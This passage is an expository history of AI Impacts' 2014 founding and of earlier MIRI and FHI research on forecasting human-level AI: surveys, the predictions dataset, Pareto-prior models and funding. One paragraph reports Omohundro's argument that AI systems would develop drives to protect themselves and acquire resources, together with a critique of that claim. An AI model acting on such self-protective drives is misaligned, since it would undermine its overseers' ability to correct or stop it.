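# The founding of AI Impacts in 2014 and the AI prediction research it took over from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute

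## AI prediction research at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, 2011 to 2014

AI Impacts is a research project that collects evidence on when and how human-level AI will arrive, meaning AI that can do roughly what a human can do intellectually. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started it in 2014. Much of its early material came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford, where researchers had spent the previous few years gathering forecasts of AI and studying whether they were reliable.

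### The two institutes

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Their stated mission was to create a "Friendly", self-improving AI, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A "Friendly" AI has humane values and keeps them as it rewrites itself. The institute took its present name in early 2013, though the *Timeline* puts the change in 2012. Luke Muehlhauser ran it from 2011 to 2015, and under him it moved from public outreach towards research.

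FHI was a university institute under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It studied large risks to humanity, AI among them, and closed in 2024.

The two groups worked together closely. Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Kaj Sotala of MIRI wrote the main papers on the quality of AI predictions. Carl Shulman wrote with Bostrom on cognitive enhancement and commented on Muehlhauser's forecasting work. MIRI commissioned Grace's study of progress in algorithms. In his review of 2013 for MIRI, Muehlhauser reported more than 100 hours spent commenting on drafts of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on machines that outthink people.

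In *When Will AI Be Created?*, a May 2013 post for MIRI, Muehlhauser explained why it matters when AI will arrive. He began with a 2009 conversation in which Yudkowsky thought it fairly obvious that people would build an AI able to improve itself within one to ten decades. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, agreed that physics allowed it but found a few thousand years more reasonable. Work on making AI safe should start now if AI is likely within decades, but other problems should come first if it is thousands of years away.

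Muehlhauser's own estimate was deliberately loose. He held that nobody could reasonably be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. That implies more than a 30% chance of AI within a century, which by his reasoning is enough to justify starting work. The estimate is much less useful for choosing between a project that would produce results in five years and one that would take forty.

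### What a timeline prediction is

A timeline prediction is a statement of when human-level AI will or will not exist. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) separated such statements from other claims about AI's future, such as conditional scenarios (if human-level AI is cheap to copy, mass unemployment will follow) and plans (scanning a brain and simulating the scan would produce an AI). The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 is a clear example of a timeline prediction because it includes both a date and a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation.

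Most forecasts are less tidy. Some authors give a range of years, some give a year by which they think AI has an even chance of arriving, and some use a phrase like "during this century", which could be a range or a deadline. Armstrong and Sotala also found forecasts of superintelligent AI and of AI slightly below human level mixed in with forecasts of human-level AI. Armstrong had to read extracts and use his judgement to reduce each forecast to a single year.

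People can also mean different things by "human-level". At AI@50, a conference in 2006, participants answered a question about when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one per cent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Muehlhauser suspected that far fewer would have said "never" if the question had been when AIs would replace humans in almost all jobs. Someone who thinks no machine can be conscious might answer "never" to the first question and still expect machines to take over accountancy and surgery. His guess is plausible, but he had no answers to the second question to compare, and many of the participants were college students. If he is right, two people with the same expectations about technology could give very different answers in a dataset because they read the question differently.

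How much precision would a good definition need? Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, tried to write one after moving to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He started from "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a term that Bostrom and Vincent Müller had used in a survey for a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Muehlhauser's version fixes four quantities:

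- the share of occupations the machine can do (95% of those that US labour statistics list);
- the standard it must reach (that of the median worker paid to do the job);
- the training time allowed (six months or less);
- the cost (no more than 10,000 times that of the human).

The forecast date can depend on what share of occupations a machine must be able to do and at what cost. A machine that can do 70% of occupations at human cost may arrive in a different decade from one that meets another standard. He noted that existing forecasts rarely specified these details.

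### Four lines of work

By early 2014 researchers in and around the two institutes were going at the question in four ways.

One approach was to collect existing predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for the Singularity Institute, searched the literature for predictions and found 95 that gave timelines, which Armstrong and Sotala then analysed. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) later published a set of case studies, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

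Another method was to ask experts. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom of FHI polled participants at a 2011 conference on machine intelligence, and Müller and Bostrom later ran the larger survey that used the HLMI definition.

The third approach was to measure past progress and extrapolate the trend. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) is an example. Muehlhauser thought the approach worth pursuing largely because it had worked for chess. In 1989 David Levy asked participants in the World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. It happened in 1997. One participant guessed that year, thirteen guessed too early, twenty-eight guessed too late (eleven of those said 2010 or later), and one said never. Kurzweil, who extrapolated the trend in chess ratings, was almost exactly right.

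But chess was a favourable case, and Muehlhauser knew of no other software trend that had held so steadily for decades. To predict when human-level AI would arrive this way, he argued, someone would need to find a measure that improves predictably and on which a particular score reliably implies human-level AI. As far as he knew, nobody had. Hardware improved predictably, but a fast enough computer does not imply human-level AI, because the software is also needed. He also listed events that could break any trend, including the end of Moore's law (the long-running growth in computing power) and a "Sputnik moment" that set off a race between governments. In 2015 he conceded that one event on the list, a tipping point in the incentives to develop AI, may have been happening when he wrote the list.

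The fourth line of research was theoretical. MIRI had built a simple online model, *The Uncertain Future*, that split the question into parts for the user to estimate separately. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) dealt with how fast a self-improving AI would gain in ability. In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) asked what can be inferred about the timing of AGI from almost no information.

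### What MIRI published in 2013

MIRI filed most of this under "strategic research", its name for work on how the future of AI is likely to unfold and what people can do now to improve it. It kept this apart from "Friendly AI research", the mathematical work on how to design a safe machine, and from "expository research", which explains finished results more clearly. Muehlhauser's review takes strategic and expository work together, because most pieces were partly both:

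- **Four papers that MIRI published itself.** These were Grace's study of algorithms, Fallenstein and Mennen's *Predicting AGI*, Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and a survey by Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy of proposed responses to catastrophic risk from AGI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly another name for human-level AI.)
- **Four papers for journals.** Armstrong and co-authors wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Shulman and Bostrom *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom *Why We Need Friendly AI*.
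- **Four chapters in the Springer volume *Singularity Hypotheses*.** The authors had written them in 2011 and 2012. They are *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, *Artificial Intelligence and the Human Mental Model*, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, and *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*.
- **Nine long blog posts.** Muehlhauser wrote five: *When Will AI Be Created?*, one on how well people can plan decades ahead, one on how policy-makers would handle AGI, one on transparency in safety-critical systems, and one on two kinds of AI expert. Yudkowsky wrote on unemployment and on a puzzle about tiny probabilities of huge stakes, Sotala on scientists with ethical worries about their own work, and Steven Kaas on the case for charities that address existential risk.
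- **Fourteen short posts.** Ten were Muehlhauser's and four Yudkowsky's. They include *What is AGI?* and *Model Combination and Adjustment*, on using several forecasting models at once.
- **Sixteen interviews with specialists.** Hadi Esmaeilzadeh talked about "dark silicon", the part of a chip that has to stay switched off, Josef Urban about automated reasoning, and Robin Hanson about serious study of the future.

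The list comes to 51 items, and only two of them, *Predicting AGI* and *When Will AI Be Created?*, are mainly about when AI will arrive. A few others give evidence on that question. *When Will AI Be Created?* was the most read item, with about 15,500 unique page views. Muehlhauser thought that evidence about AI timelines was hard to find without a lot of work, and what MIRI did find moved his views only slightly.

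### A forecast from almost no information

On 1 December, MIRI (2013) announced a working paper by Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI research associate, and Alex Mennen, a student at the University of California, Berkeley. They asked when researchers would first have a clear idea of how much work remained before AGI, rather than when AGI would arrive. In the metaphor from their introduction, which MIRI's *New Paper* post reprints, they asked when the plane would start taxiing to the runway, not when it would take off.

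They model the wait as a Pareto distribution, which puts a good deal of probability on the near future and spreads the rest over a very long tail. An AI-generated abstract of the paper lists three justifications, two of which are easy to work through.

The first is dimensional analysis. Suppose all anyone knows is that a field has worked for *t* years without reaching the taxiing stage. The chance of waiting at least *s* years more can then depend only on the ratio of *s* to *t*, because there is no other length of time in the problem to compare with. If the same has to hold next year and every year after, the chance of still waiting must have the form

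(*t* / (*t* + *s*))^*a*

where the exponent *a* sets how fast the chance falls. This is the Pareto distribution.

The second is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1 in *n* + 2 after *n* trials that all failed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, applies it to AGI by counting each year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956 as a failed trial. That made 65 failures by 2021, and so a chance of 1 in 67 for the following year. The chance of *s* more years without success is the product of the yearly chances of failure, (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 1 + *s*), which is the formula above with an exponent of 1.

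(The third justification concerns stable distributions, a family that turns up when many independent quantities add together. Most of its members have tails of the Pareto kind.)

If the field is about 60 years old and the exponent is 1, the median wait is another 60 years. The chance that taxiing starts is 1 in 7 within ten years and 1 in 3 within thirty, and the chance that it takes more than 540 years is 1 in 10. A bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years would give the first decade a probability of less than 1%. Fallenstein and Mennen concluded from this contrast that someone who accepts the Pareto model should give much more weight to strategies that bring benefits soon than someone with the same median and a less skewed distribution.

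The conclusion about strategy is more robust than the median. An exponent of 2 lowers the median to 25 years and an exponent of one half raises it to 180, and ignorance alone does not determine which is right. Counting calendar years is also questionable, because it treats 1975, when few people worked on AI, as equal to 2013. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), by Tom Davidson, has the same starting point but also counts researcher-years and computing power as trials. Davidson says that different users will get different results, and his own was a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. Fallenstein and Mennen's formula with an exponent of 1 gives a 59% chance of taxiing by the same year. Taxiing should come before take-off, so some gap is expected, but much of it probably comes from the inputs. There is also no agreed test for taxiing. Researchers who disagree about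 how far off AGI is will disagree about whether anyone has a clear idea of the distance, which makes the forecast very hard to score.

AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015) gives the paper one entry, with the median of about 60 years, and the entry was still there after an update in November 2022. It fits the list slightly awkwardly, because the list is for claims about when human-level AI will exist, while the 60 years are the time until the sign that it is close. AI Impacts does not seem to have built anything on the model.

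### No common record

No one was responsible for maintaining this work. Armstrong and Sotala had put the 95 predictions online in a spreadsheet with their paper. Survey results were scattered across papers and web pages by different authors, who had asked different questions. *When Will AI Be Created?* came closest to bringing the work together. In it, Muehlhauser summarised several surveys in a footnote, cited the database of predictions and discussed trends in hardware and software. It was a single post, which he offered as something for others to build on.

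The evidence that nobody had done so comes from people with some stake in the answer. In *How AI timelines are estimated*, Grace (2015) said AI Impacts' list of analyses was short despite a low bar for entry, and blamed this partly on the project's own oversights and partly on "the world's neglect of worthy research". AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions* put the MIRI dataset and the surveys on one chart and described them as all the public predictions the project knew of. Muehlhauser had followed what he called a "small field" since 2011 and had run MIRI for most of that time, so he would probably have known of an earlier collection. In October 2015 he sent readers to AI Impacts for both the surveys and the predictions, and he was still recommending that someone repeat Müller and Bostrom's survey every three or five years.

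## How AI Impacts was founded, housed and paid for

AI Impacts began while MIRI was cutting back on the kind of research that AI Impacts would do. MIRI announced the cut in April 2013 and went further in June 2014, and by 1 September 2014 Grace and Christiano had a website about the future of AI. According to the records of those years, the two, who both had ties to MIRI, started the project for their own reasons and MIRI then housed it, rather than MIRI simply passing the work to them as the order of events might suggest.

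### MIRI turns to mathematics

In its strategy for 2013, MIRI (2013) reported that it now did only research. A new organisation, CFAR, had taken on its rationality training, and Singularity University had acquired its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. MIRI also made the mathematics of Friendly AI its new research priority. It planned to spend little on expository work and a minority of the budget on strategic research, which included predictions of AI.

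MIRI still thought that more strategic research would be very valuable if it was good, and Carl Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on it. But few people knew enough to contribute, and newcomers struggled to catch up because most of the existing analysis had not been written up clearly. MIRI also expected mathematics to do better in universities than strategic research. A paper on AI strategy rests on several assumptions that a reader may reject, whereas a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without caring about AI risk. MIRI gave the example of Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, who commented on one of its draft results within hours of it appearing on MIRI's blog.

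In its 2013 strategy, MIRI mentioned Christiano only as the lead author of a paper it cited as Friendly AI mathematics. It did not mention Grace, although it published her study of algorithms that year.

In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (June 2014), MIRI went further and said it would finish a few strategic projects and then do less of this work. It would leave most of the work to FHI, to two newer groups if they hired researchers, and to "some others". The newer groups were the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which MIRI placed at MIT. Neither Grace nor AI Impacts appears in the plan. Christiano appears once, as a frequent participant in MIRI's workshops and the lead organiser of SPARC, a summer camp for mathematically talented students that MIRI helped fund.

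The omission doesn't matter much, because Grace and Christiano may not have had a public site in June, and "some others" could include them. But the plan does show that MIRI first had university groups in mind.

In its review of 2014, MIRI reported the planned decrease and counted 15 strategic analyses, 5 papers and 54 interviews with experts. The interviews make the total look larger than it was, since MIRI had begun nearly all of them in 2013 or early 2014. It stopped prioritizing them in mid-2014 because the returns seemed to be diminishing. By the time of the review, MIRI had four full-time technical researchers, up from one at the start of 2014.

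### From ranking causes to studying AI

By its own account, AI Impacts grew out of an experiment in using structured arguments and repeated discussion to judge which philanthropic causes deserve priority. Its founders turned to AI risk when they realised how little anyone had researched or documented the considerations involved, even though many decisions, including their own, depended on them. They also saw plenty of useful projects that nobody was doing. At the same time, they replaced the structured arguments, which they had found fragile, with a more forgiving "knowledge web".

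MIRI had also complained in 2013 about the lack of clear written analysis, which it saw as a reason to spend its money elsewhere. The same shortage led Grace and Christiano to start writing.

AI Impacts wrote its account some years after the events. The best evidence from 2014 is an email conversation of 26 March, which the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours published. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano on Cause Prioritization Research*, Christiano and Grace (2014) discussed how to compare causes and who should pay for the comparison. Grace, then a research assistant at MIRI, interviewed Christiano, then a PhD student in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. She told readers that he was her boyfriend and that they should take his inclusion as an expert "with a grain of salt".

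Christiano defined cause prioritisation broadly, as any research that helps people choose which general areas to look into for the best philanthropic effect. He thought it was a very strong contender for the best thing to be doing at the time. He expected the main benefit to come from researchers building up expertise over a long period until philanthropy as a whole was many times better informed, rather than from finding a charity twice as effective as the last one. He said he had reached these views largely by a priori reasoning and was hesitant to speak with authority.

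Some of his advice reads like a plan for AI Impacts. He recommended taking small questions about particular causes and thoroughly collecting the empirical evidence and expert opinion on each. He expected early efforts to be useful mainly for what they taught about method, such as how to combine differing opinions and how confident an answer to hope for. When Grace asked for examples of high-value past work, one of the three he gave was a group of arguments about existential risk, the long-run future and the effects of AI. He thought most of the benefit from those arguments would come only after someone had clarified them and made them more robust.

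Neither of them mentioned AI Impacts or any plan to build a website. The conversation confirms that they were thinking hard about ranking causes five months before the site appeared, but not that they had tried the structured arguments.

On 5 September 2014, 80,000 Hours published another piece by Grace, *Cause prioritization research* (Grace, 2014). It described a "shallow investigation" of the field, a term she borrowed from the charity evaluator GiveWell. She did the investigation with Nick Beckstead's help, drawing on conversations with eight people. *Cause prioritization research* covered why the research matters, who does it, who funds or uses it, and how others could contribute. The AI site was already public by then, so the move from cause prioritization to AI was probably more gradual than AI Impacts' short account suggests.

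### Two versions of a website

*MIRI's September newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2014), of 1 September 2014, is the first public notice of the site that can be dated. According to an AI-generated abstract, it lists the launch of an AI website by Christiano and Grace among the month's news. The site probably launched in August, though it could have been a little earlier.

The familiar version of the AI Impacts website dates from January 2015. In *An improved “AI Impacts” website*, MIRI said that it had received a donation specifically to improve the site, but gave neither the donor's name nor the amount. It credited the original site to Christiano, a "frequent MIRI collaborator", and Grace, by then a part-time MIRI researcher. MIRI worked with them to move the old content to a sturdier platform and improve some of it.

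The new site's blog opened on 9 January. *The AI Impacts Blog* (Grace, 2015) set out two premises. One is that the details of how human-level AI arrives matter, since having seven years to prepare is very different from having seventy, and a transition that takes a week is very different from one that takes a decade. Muehlhauser had given a similar reason in 2013 for caring about arrival dates.

The other premise is that available data and reasoning can "substantially educate our guesses" about those details. For example, researchers can track progress in parts of AI or estimate how much computer hardware would be equivalent to the human brain. Grace was more hopeful about this than Muehlhauser, whose search for evidence on timelines had barely changed his views. AI Impacts was in effect a bet that a patient search for small pieces of evidence would do better.

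Grace wanted the results to help researchers and funders decide how to prepare for advanced AI and whether preparing for it deserved priority over the world's other pressing problems.

She named herself and Christiano as the site's two authors. Most of the visible work was hers. She wrote the opening post and two others published the same day about nuclear weapons as a technological leap. All ten posts that AI Impacts lists from 11 February to 15 July 2015 are also under her name. They cover the price of hardware, a conversation with a neuroscientist, a new donations page and the results of a January workshop on "multipolar" AI (futures in which no single AI or group dominates). Christiano's share of the research pages is harder to establish.

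### How a research page works

In her opening post, Grace described the site as something like a brief encyclopedia of "semi-original AI forecasting research". Its writers break a large question into smaller ones until they reach one that evidence can answer. Her example starts with whether AI will pass human level in a sudden spurt or by small steps. That leads to whether AI software often makes sudden progress, then to when technology in general does, and finally to why explosives improved so suddenly when nuclear weapons arrived, which someone can research in a library.

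Each of these smaller questions or bodies of evidence has its own page, which opens with the conclusion and puts the support underneath. A typical page covers the cost of TEPS (traversed edges per second), a measure of how fast a computer moves information around a network. It begins with AI Impacts' finding that a powerful supercomputer supplies a billion TEPS for around $0.26 an hour, counting only hardware and energy. In the next sentence, AI Impacts warns that it does not know whether anyone sells it more cheaply.

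AI Impacts also aims to revise its pages continuously as disagreements come up, and to note those disagreements on the page.

AI Impacts does not explain why the older format was fragile, but the reason is easy to imagine. Someone might argue that AI risk should come before malaria because human-level AI is likely this century, because it will be dangerous if nobody prepares, and because preparation now would help. A reader who rejects any one of these steps has no reason to accept the conclusion. In a web of pages, the same reader can reject the page on dates and still use the page on hardware prices. But anyone who wants an overall probability has to combine the pages themselves, and two readers may combine them differently.

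Constant revision also has a drawback, since a figure can change after someone has cited it. When Muehlhauser cited the site in 2015, he linked to an archived copy of each page beside the live one, as he did for his other sources.

Grace intended the blog for the most interesting findings, which she thought would otherwise get lost in the network of pages.

### Who paid

The donation for the rebuilt site went to MIRI, which had a fund earmarked for the project in spring 2015. AI Impacts put up its own donations page on 21 May. Six weeks later, it no longer had immediate funding worries.

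Grace (2015) announced two grants in *New funding for AI Impacts* on 4 July. FHI gave $8,700 to support the work until September 2015, and FLI gave $49,310 for the following year. Together they would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016, with a little left for workshops and the website. Grace wrote that the project no longer urgently needed support. She expected to spend further donations on contract work, guest research, short collaborations and data collection that others could do.

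The FLI money came from a contest that distributed about $7 million from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project for work on keeping AI robust and beneficial. AI Impacts received less than 1% of it. *AI Researcher Katja Grace* (Kumar, 2016), an article for FLI, gives $49,310 as the amount recommended and lists Grace as a research associate at MIRI. Its project summary describes two pieces of work under way, a comparison of the brain's power with that of supercomputers and a search for sudden jumps in other technologies, and a plan to publish the results as accessible articles in the public domain.

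The grant reached the project through MIRI. In *Grants and fundraisers* (2015), MIRI counted the $49,310 as part of its own $299,310 award, with the other $250,000 going to its mathematical research over three years. The arrangement resembles fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives money on behalf of a smaller project that is not a legal entity.

AI Impacts was a small operation by MIRI's standards. The two grants add up to $58,010, less than 5% of the $1,237,557 that MIRI raised in contributions in 2014. Hosting it probably took little of MIRI's money or attention. In a note to its review of 2014, MIRI said it was happy to support strategic research of this kind if someone had earmarked funds for it and it took little management, but would otherwise concentrate on its technical programme.

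### Was it a handoff?

If MIRI had handed its prediction research to AI Impacts, there should be some evidence, such as an announcement or a transfer of staff or files.

The MIRI dataset is the closest thing to a transfer from MIRI to AI Impacts. AI Impacts published a page about it in May 2015, and Grace thanked MIRI for making the collection. But the spreadsheet was already public, so anyone could have used it. Muehlhauser's October 2015 list of sources includes one data file from MIRI and another from AI Impacts, which is consistent with AI Impacts having copied MIRI's file and then edited it.

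In its announcement of the rebuilt site, MIRI mentioned moving "the old content", which came from the site that Grace and Christiano had already made. This wording can also be misread as describing a transfer.

MIRI's review of 2014 suggests that it had not handed off the work. MIRI planned to contribute more articles to AI Impacts until the earmarked money ran out, which may only mean that it would keep paying for some of Grace's hours. Either way, MIRI was still taking part in the work in early 2015, as long as a donor paid for it.

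The evidence for a handoff is therefore mostly the timing and the people involved. MIRI said in June 2014 that it would leave such research to others, and within three months a member of its staff had helped to launch a site that did it. It is quite possible that Grace discussed this with MIRI's management and that MIRI's withdrawal made room for the project. But no document from 2013 to 2015 records a decision to hand over the research, and AI Impacts' account of its origin mentions MIRI only as the place where it is based.

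Muehlhauser was well placed to know, because he ran MIRI when the site appeared. In an October 2015 report on timelines, he wrote that Grace and Christiano had published much of the best recent forecasting work at AI Impacts (Muehlhauser, 2015). He added in a footnote that their work "builds on" earlier forecasting by FHI, MIRI, Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and others. If he thought his former institute had handed over a programme, he would probably have chosen a stronger phrase. He also listed MIRI alongside Kurzweil and Moravec, whose published forecasts anyone could build on.

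He was not a neutral judge of the project's importance, because he had hosted it at MIRI and was now writing for Open Philanthropy, which had helped to fund the FLI contest. Still, he said that his report leaned heavily on AI Impacts pages, which make up 22 of the 48 items in his list of sources. They did not make him much more certain. He wrote that people know "very little" about timelines, and his 70% confidence interval ran from about 10 to 120 years. On this evidence, Grace's second premise had so far held up better for organising what people knew than for narrowing a forecast.

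### Staff and status since then

The project grew beyond one part-time researcher but stayed at MIRI. Its staff list, last edited on 12 October 2023, includes four people working full-time: Rick Korzekwa, Zach Stein-Perlman, Harlan Stewart and Jeffrey Heninger.

All four have since left. In 2026 AI Impacts lists Grace as its only researcher, with Caitlin Elizondo and Jimmy Rintjema in support roles. The 2023 staff are listed among 18 past contributors, as is Christiano. AI Impacts does not say when people left, so the size of the team in 2025 is uncertain. It still lists MIRI as its base, and it publishes through its main site, a wiki, the blog and research reports.

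Some of the project's information about itself is out of date. Its page for job applicants lists three regular staff and describes AI Impacts as both not hiring and accepting applications. These errors are trivial, but they matter slightly more because the project promised to keep revising its pages. One researcher now has more than ten years of pages to look after. Anyone using an older figure from the site, such as a hardware price, should check when AI Impacts last updated it.

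## The collection of published predictions

The people who worked on the MIRI dataset put their spreadsheets online at each stage, so anyone can trace it from MIRI through FHI to AI Impacts. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter gathered the predictions, Kaj Sotala sorted them into categories, and Stuart Armstrong gave each one a date. AI Impacts edited the list in 2015 and used a different method to date the predictions. Grace later found a mistake in the 2012 analysis that invalidated one of its main conclusions.

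### Turning statements into dates

The collection contained 257 predictions made between 1950 and 2012. It was that large because the team counted almost any claim about what AI will or won't do, including the philosophical argument that computers cannot think because they have no bodies. Only 95 included a date for human-level AI or enough information for Armstrong to infer one. Armstrong (2012) noted in *AI timeline predictions*, his first analysis of the data, that very few gave a year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving.

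Five days after that analysis he released the spreadsheet. In *AI timeline prediction data*, Armstrong also gave his rules for reducing each statement to a single "median" year:

- If the person gave a range, he took the midpoint and rounded down.
- If the person gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- If the entry summed up several experts' opinions, he took the prediction of the median expert.
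- If the person gave a date only for AI somewhat below human level, or far above it, he took that date without adjusting it. There were few of either kind, in roughly equal numbers.

Phrases like "during this century" don't fit the rules, so Armstrong decided how to treat them case by case. A prediction of AI "during this century" made in 2010 has a median of 2055 if the phrase counts as a range and 2100 if it counts as a deadline.

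He knew that other readers might choose different dates, so he released a second copy of the data without his. He asked people to make their own estimates from that copy, to fix their criteria in advance, and to report the results whether or not they matched his. The list included his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stood by.

### What Armstrong and Sotala concluded

Armstrong and Sotala published the full analysis later that year as *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Their main complaint was that the predicted dates varied so widely. Predictions fifty years apart were common, and seven of the 95 fell after 2100. They argued that if people with similar training reach such different answers, the answers probably don't come from the training.

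They also found that predictions clustered around dates when human-level AI would be 16 to 25 years away. This range included 21 of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts and 13 of the 33 they attributed to non-experts, or 36% of the dataset. A popular explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant but too far away for anyone to prove it wrong during the predictor's career.

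The cluster is weaker evidence for that explanation than it looks. Armstrong set out to check the stereotype that predictions fall 20 to 30 years ahead, but noticed that 15 to 25 years fit the data better. A range chosen after seeing the results tends to contain more predictions than one chosen beforehand. Muehlhauser later suggested a more innocent explanation for similar figures, that people with no idea when a technology will arrive may generally say 10 to 50 years because anything sooner needs a clear path and anything later feels overconfident.

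The predictions gave little support to another popular theory, the "Maes-Garreau law", which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named in 2007. It holds that people predict that AI will arrive around the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases. Only 12 of those predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of the expected death.

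Armstrong and Sotala then looked at the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. Most came from before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when interest and funding fell sharply. These predictors had expected AI to take about as long as later predictors did, which suggested to Armstrong and Sotala that the later predictions suffered from the same biases. Armstrong had noted one difference in his first analysis. Until the 1990s, nobody in the dataset gave a date more than fifty years away, partly because early sceptics tended to say that AI was impossible rather than give a date.

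This agreed with research on expert judgement, which finds that experts do badly at one-off tasks where they get no feedback. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that no category of predictor stood out, and that people should be much less certain about any date for AI.

### Five famous predictions

Armstrong, Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh summarised these findings again in their 2014 paper, most of which covers five case studies. They used the cases to test whether a careful reader could have told good predictions from bad ones when they were made.

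The earliest prediction is in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organisers thought that ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues tried to judge the proposal without hindsight. They found a well-organised plan by people who had built computers and programming languages, and concluded that it would have seemed the most reliable forecast available. The forecast was badly wrong. The organisers had a few formal models of things like abstraction and assumed that the rest would follow.

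Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, attacked the field in 1965 in *Alchemy and AI*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. He predicted that the optimism would fade, and he correctly identified ambiguity and context in language as things computers would struggle with. But he went too far in concluding that no one could make direct progress towards intelligent machines with digital computers. Armstrong and colleagues thought that readers in 1965 had good reasons to trust the AI researchers over Dreyfus, but would have been mistaken to do so.

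John Searle's 1980 paper on the "Chinese room" is an odd choice, because he wasn't making a forecast. He imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions, without understanding the language, and argued that a computer program understands no more than the man does. Armstrong and colleagues drew three predictions from the intuitions behind this:

- Philosophical work on the gap between handling symbols and understanding them may help people design AI.
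- The AI of the time, which worked by manipulating symbols with suggestive names, would not succeed.
- A project that uses brain-like parts is more likely to succeed than one that copies what the mind does.

They thought it was too early to judge the claim about brain-like parts, and counted the other two as correct because researchers had moved away from symbolic AI. That shift is good evidence that symbolic AI had fallen short of expectations, but much weaker evidence that philosophy had helped anyone design the methods that followed.

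The Kurzweil case is the only one that was scored. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues split into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 judgements of these statements, taken in random order, and accepted predictions that came true as late as 2011. They judged 27% true and 15% weakly true, a success rate of 42%. Reviews that Kurzweil had commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues were impressed by the 42% because many of the predictions were specific, though they admitted that it is hard to tell in hindsight how obvious a prediction was. They advised paying more attention to his model, which extends exponential trends in computing, than to his judgement.

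Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems in general would develop "drives" to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, even if their only goal were to play good chess. Armstrong and colleagues accepted that an AI could develop such drives, but thought the claim that most would needed further assumptions. They offered people as a counterexample, since many turn down power and make little effort to become more rational.

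The general conclusions were that all the predictors were overconfident and that predictions from explicit models did better than those from intuition. The five cases illustrate these conclusions but are weak evidence for them, because they were chosen for their fame.

AI Impacts does not seem to have continued the case studies. Its work on old predictions mostly compares them, as a group, with newer ones. The nearest successor came from outside the project. In 2016 Muehlhauser added a study of past forecasts to his work on timelines, reading several histories of AI and tracing many predictions back to their original sources. He found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, that people often exaggerate how much there was, and that for some time afterwards few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. He guessed, without confidence, that he would have found Dreyfus persuasive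 in the 1960s. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy later worked with Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research on the track records of past futurists, and wrote on his blog, *Cold Takes*, that earlier searches had mainly shown how hard such records are to judge.

### AI Impacts' edit

AI Impacts concentrated on the spreadsheet. Its changes, which AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* lists, were mostly deletions. It removed:

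- the summary results of large surveys, which the original had counted as single predictions;
- duplicates of the same prediction from different sources;
- predictions that one person had made less than ten years apart;
- data that someone seemed to have collected in a biased way, where AI Impacts could not correct the bias;
- entries that did not seem to be about general AI.

It also corrected small typing errors and added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed. The list still shrank from 95 predictions to 65, so AI Impacts must have deleted more than 30. The deleted entries are on the last sheet of the new spreadsheet, most of them with a reason. Without that sheet, nobody could reproduce the edit from the list of rules, because AI Impacts says it may also have removed some entries for "other similar reasons".

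With Armstrong's method of dating, the edit left the median at 2030 and moved the mean from 2040 to 2046. AI Impacts did not repeat Armstrong and Sotala's tests on the shorter list. Their findings were mostly matters of judgement, such as whether two groups were visibly different, and AI Impacts thought it might judge differently even on the same data.

### minPY and maxIY

The bigger change was in how to read a statement. Armstrong gave every prediction one year. AI Impacts asked what the statement implied about two things, and recorded one or both:

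- **minPY**, the minimum probable year, is the earliest year from which the statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not.
- **maxIY**, the maximum improbable year, is the latest year at which the statement implies that human-level AI is less likely than not.

Someone who says that AI will arrive in about 2045 gets 2045 for both maxIY and minPY. Someone who rejects the idea of human-level AI in 2050 gets a maxIY of 2050 and no minPY, because they haven't given a year by which AI is likely.

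In 2010, one person might say that AI will come in about 100 years, and another that it will come within 100 years.

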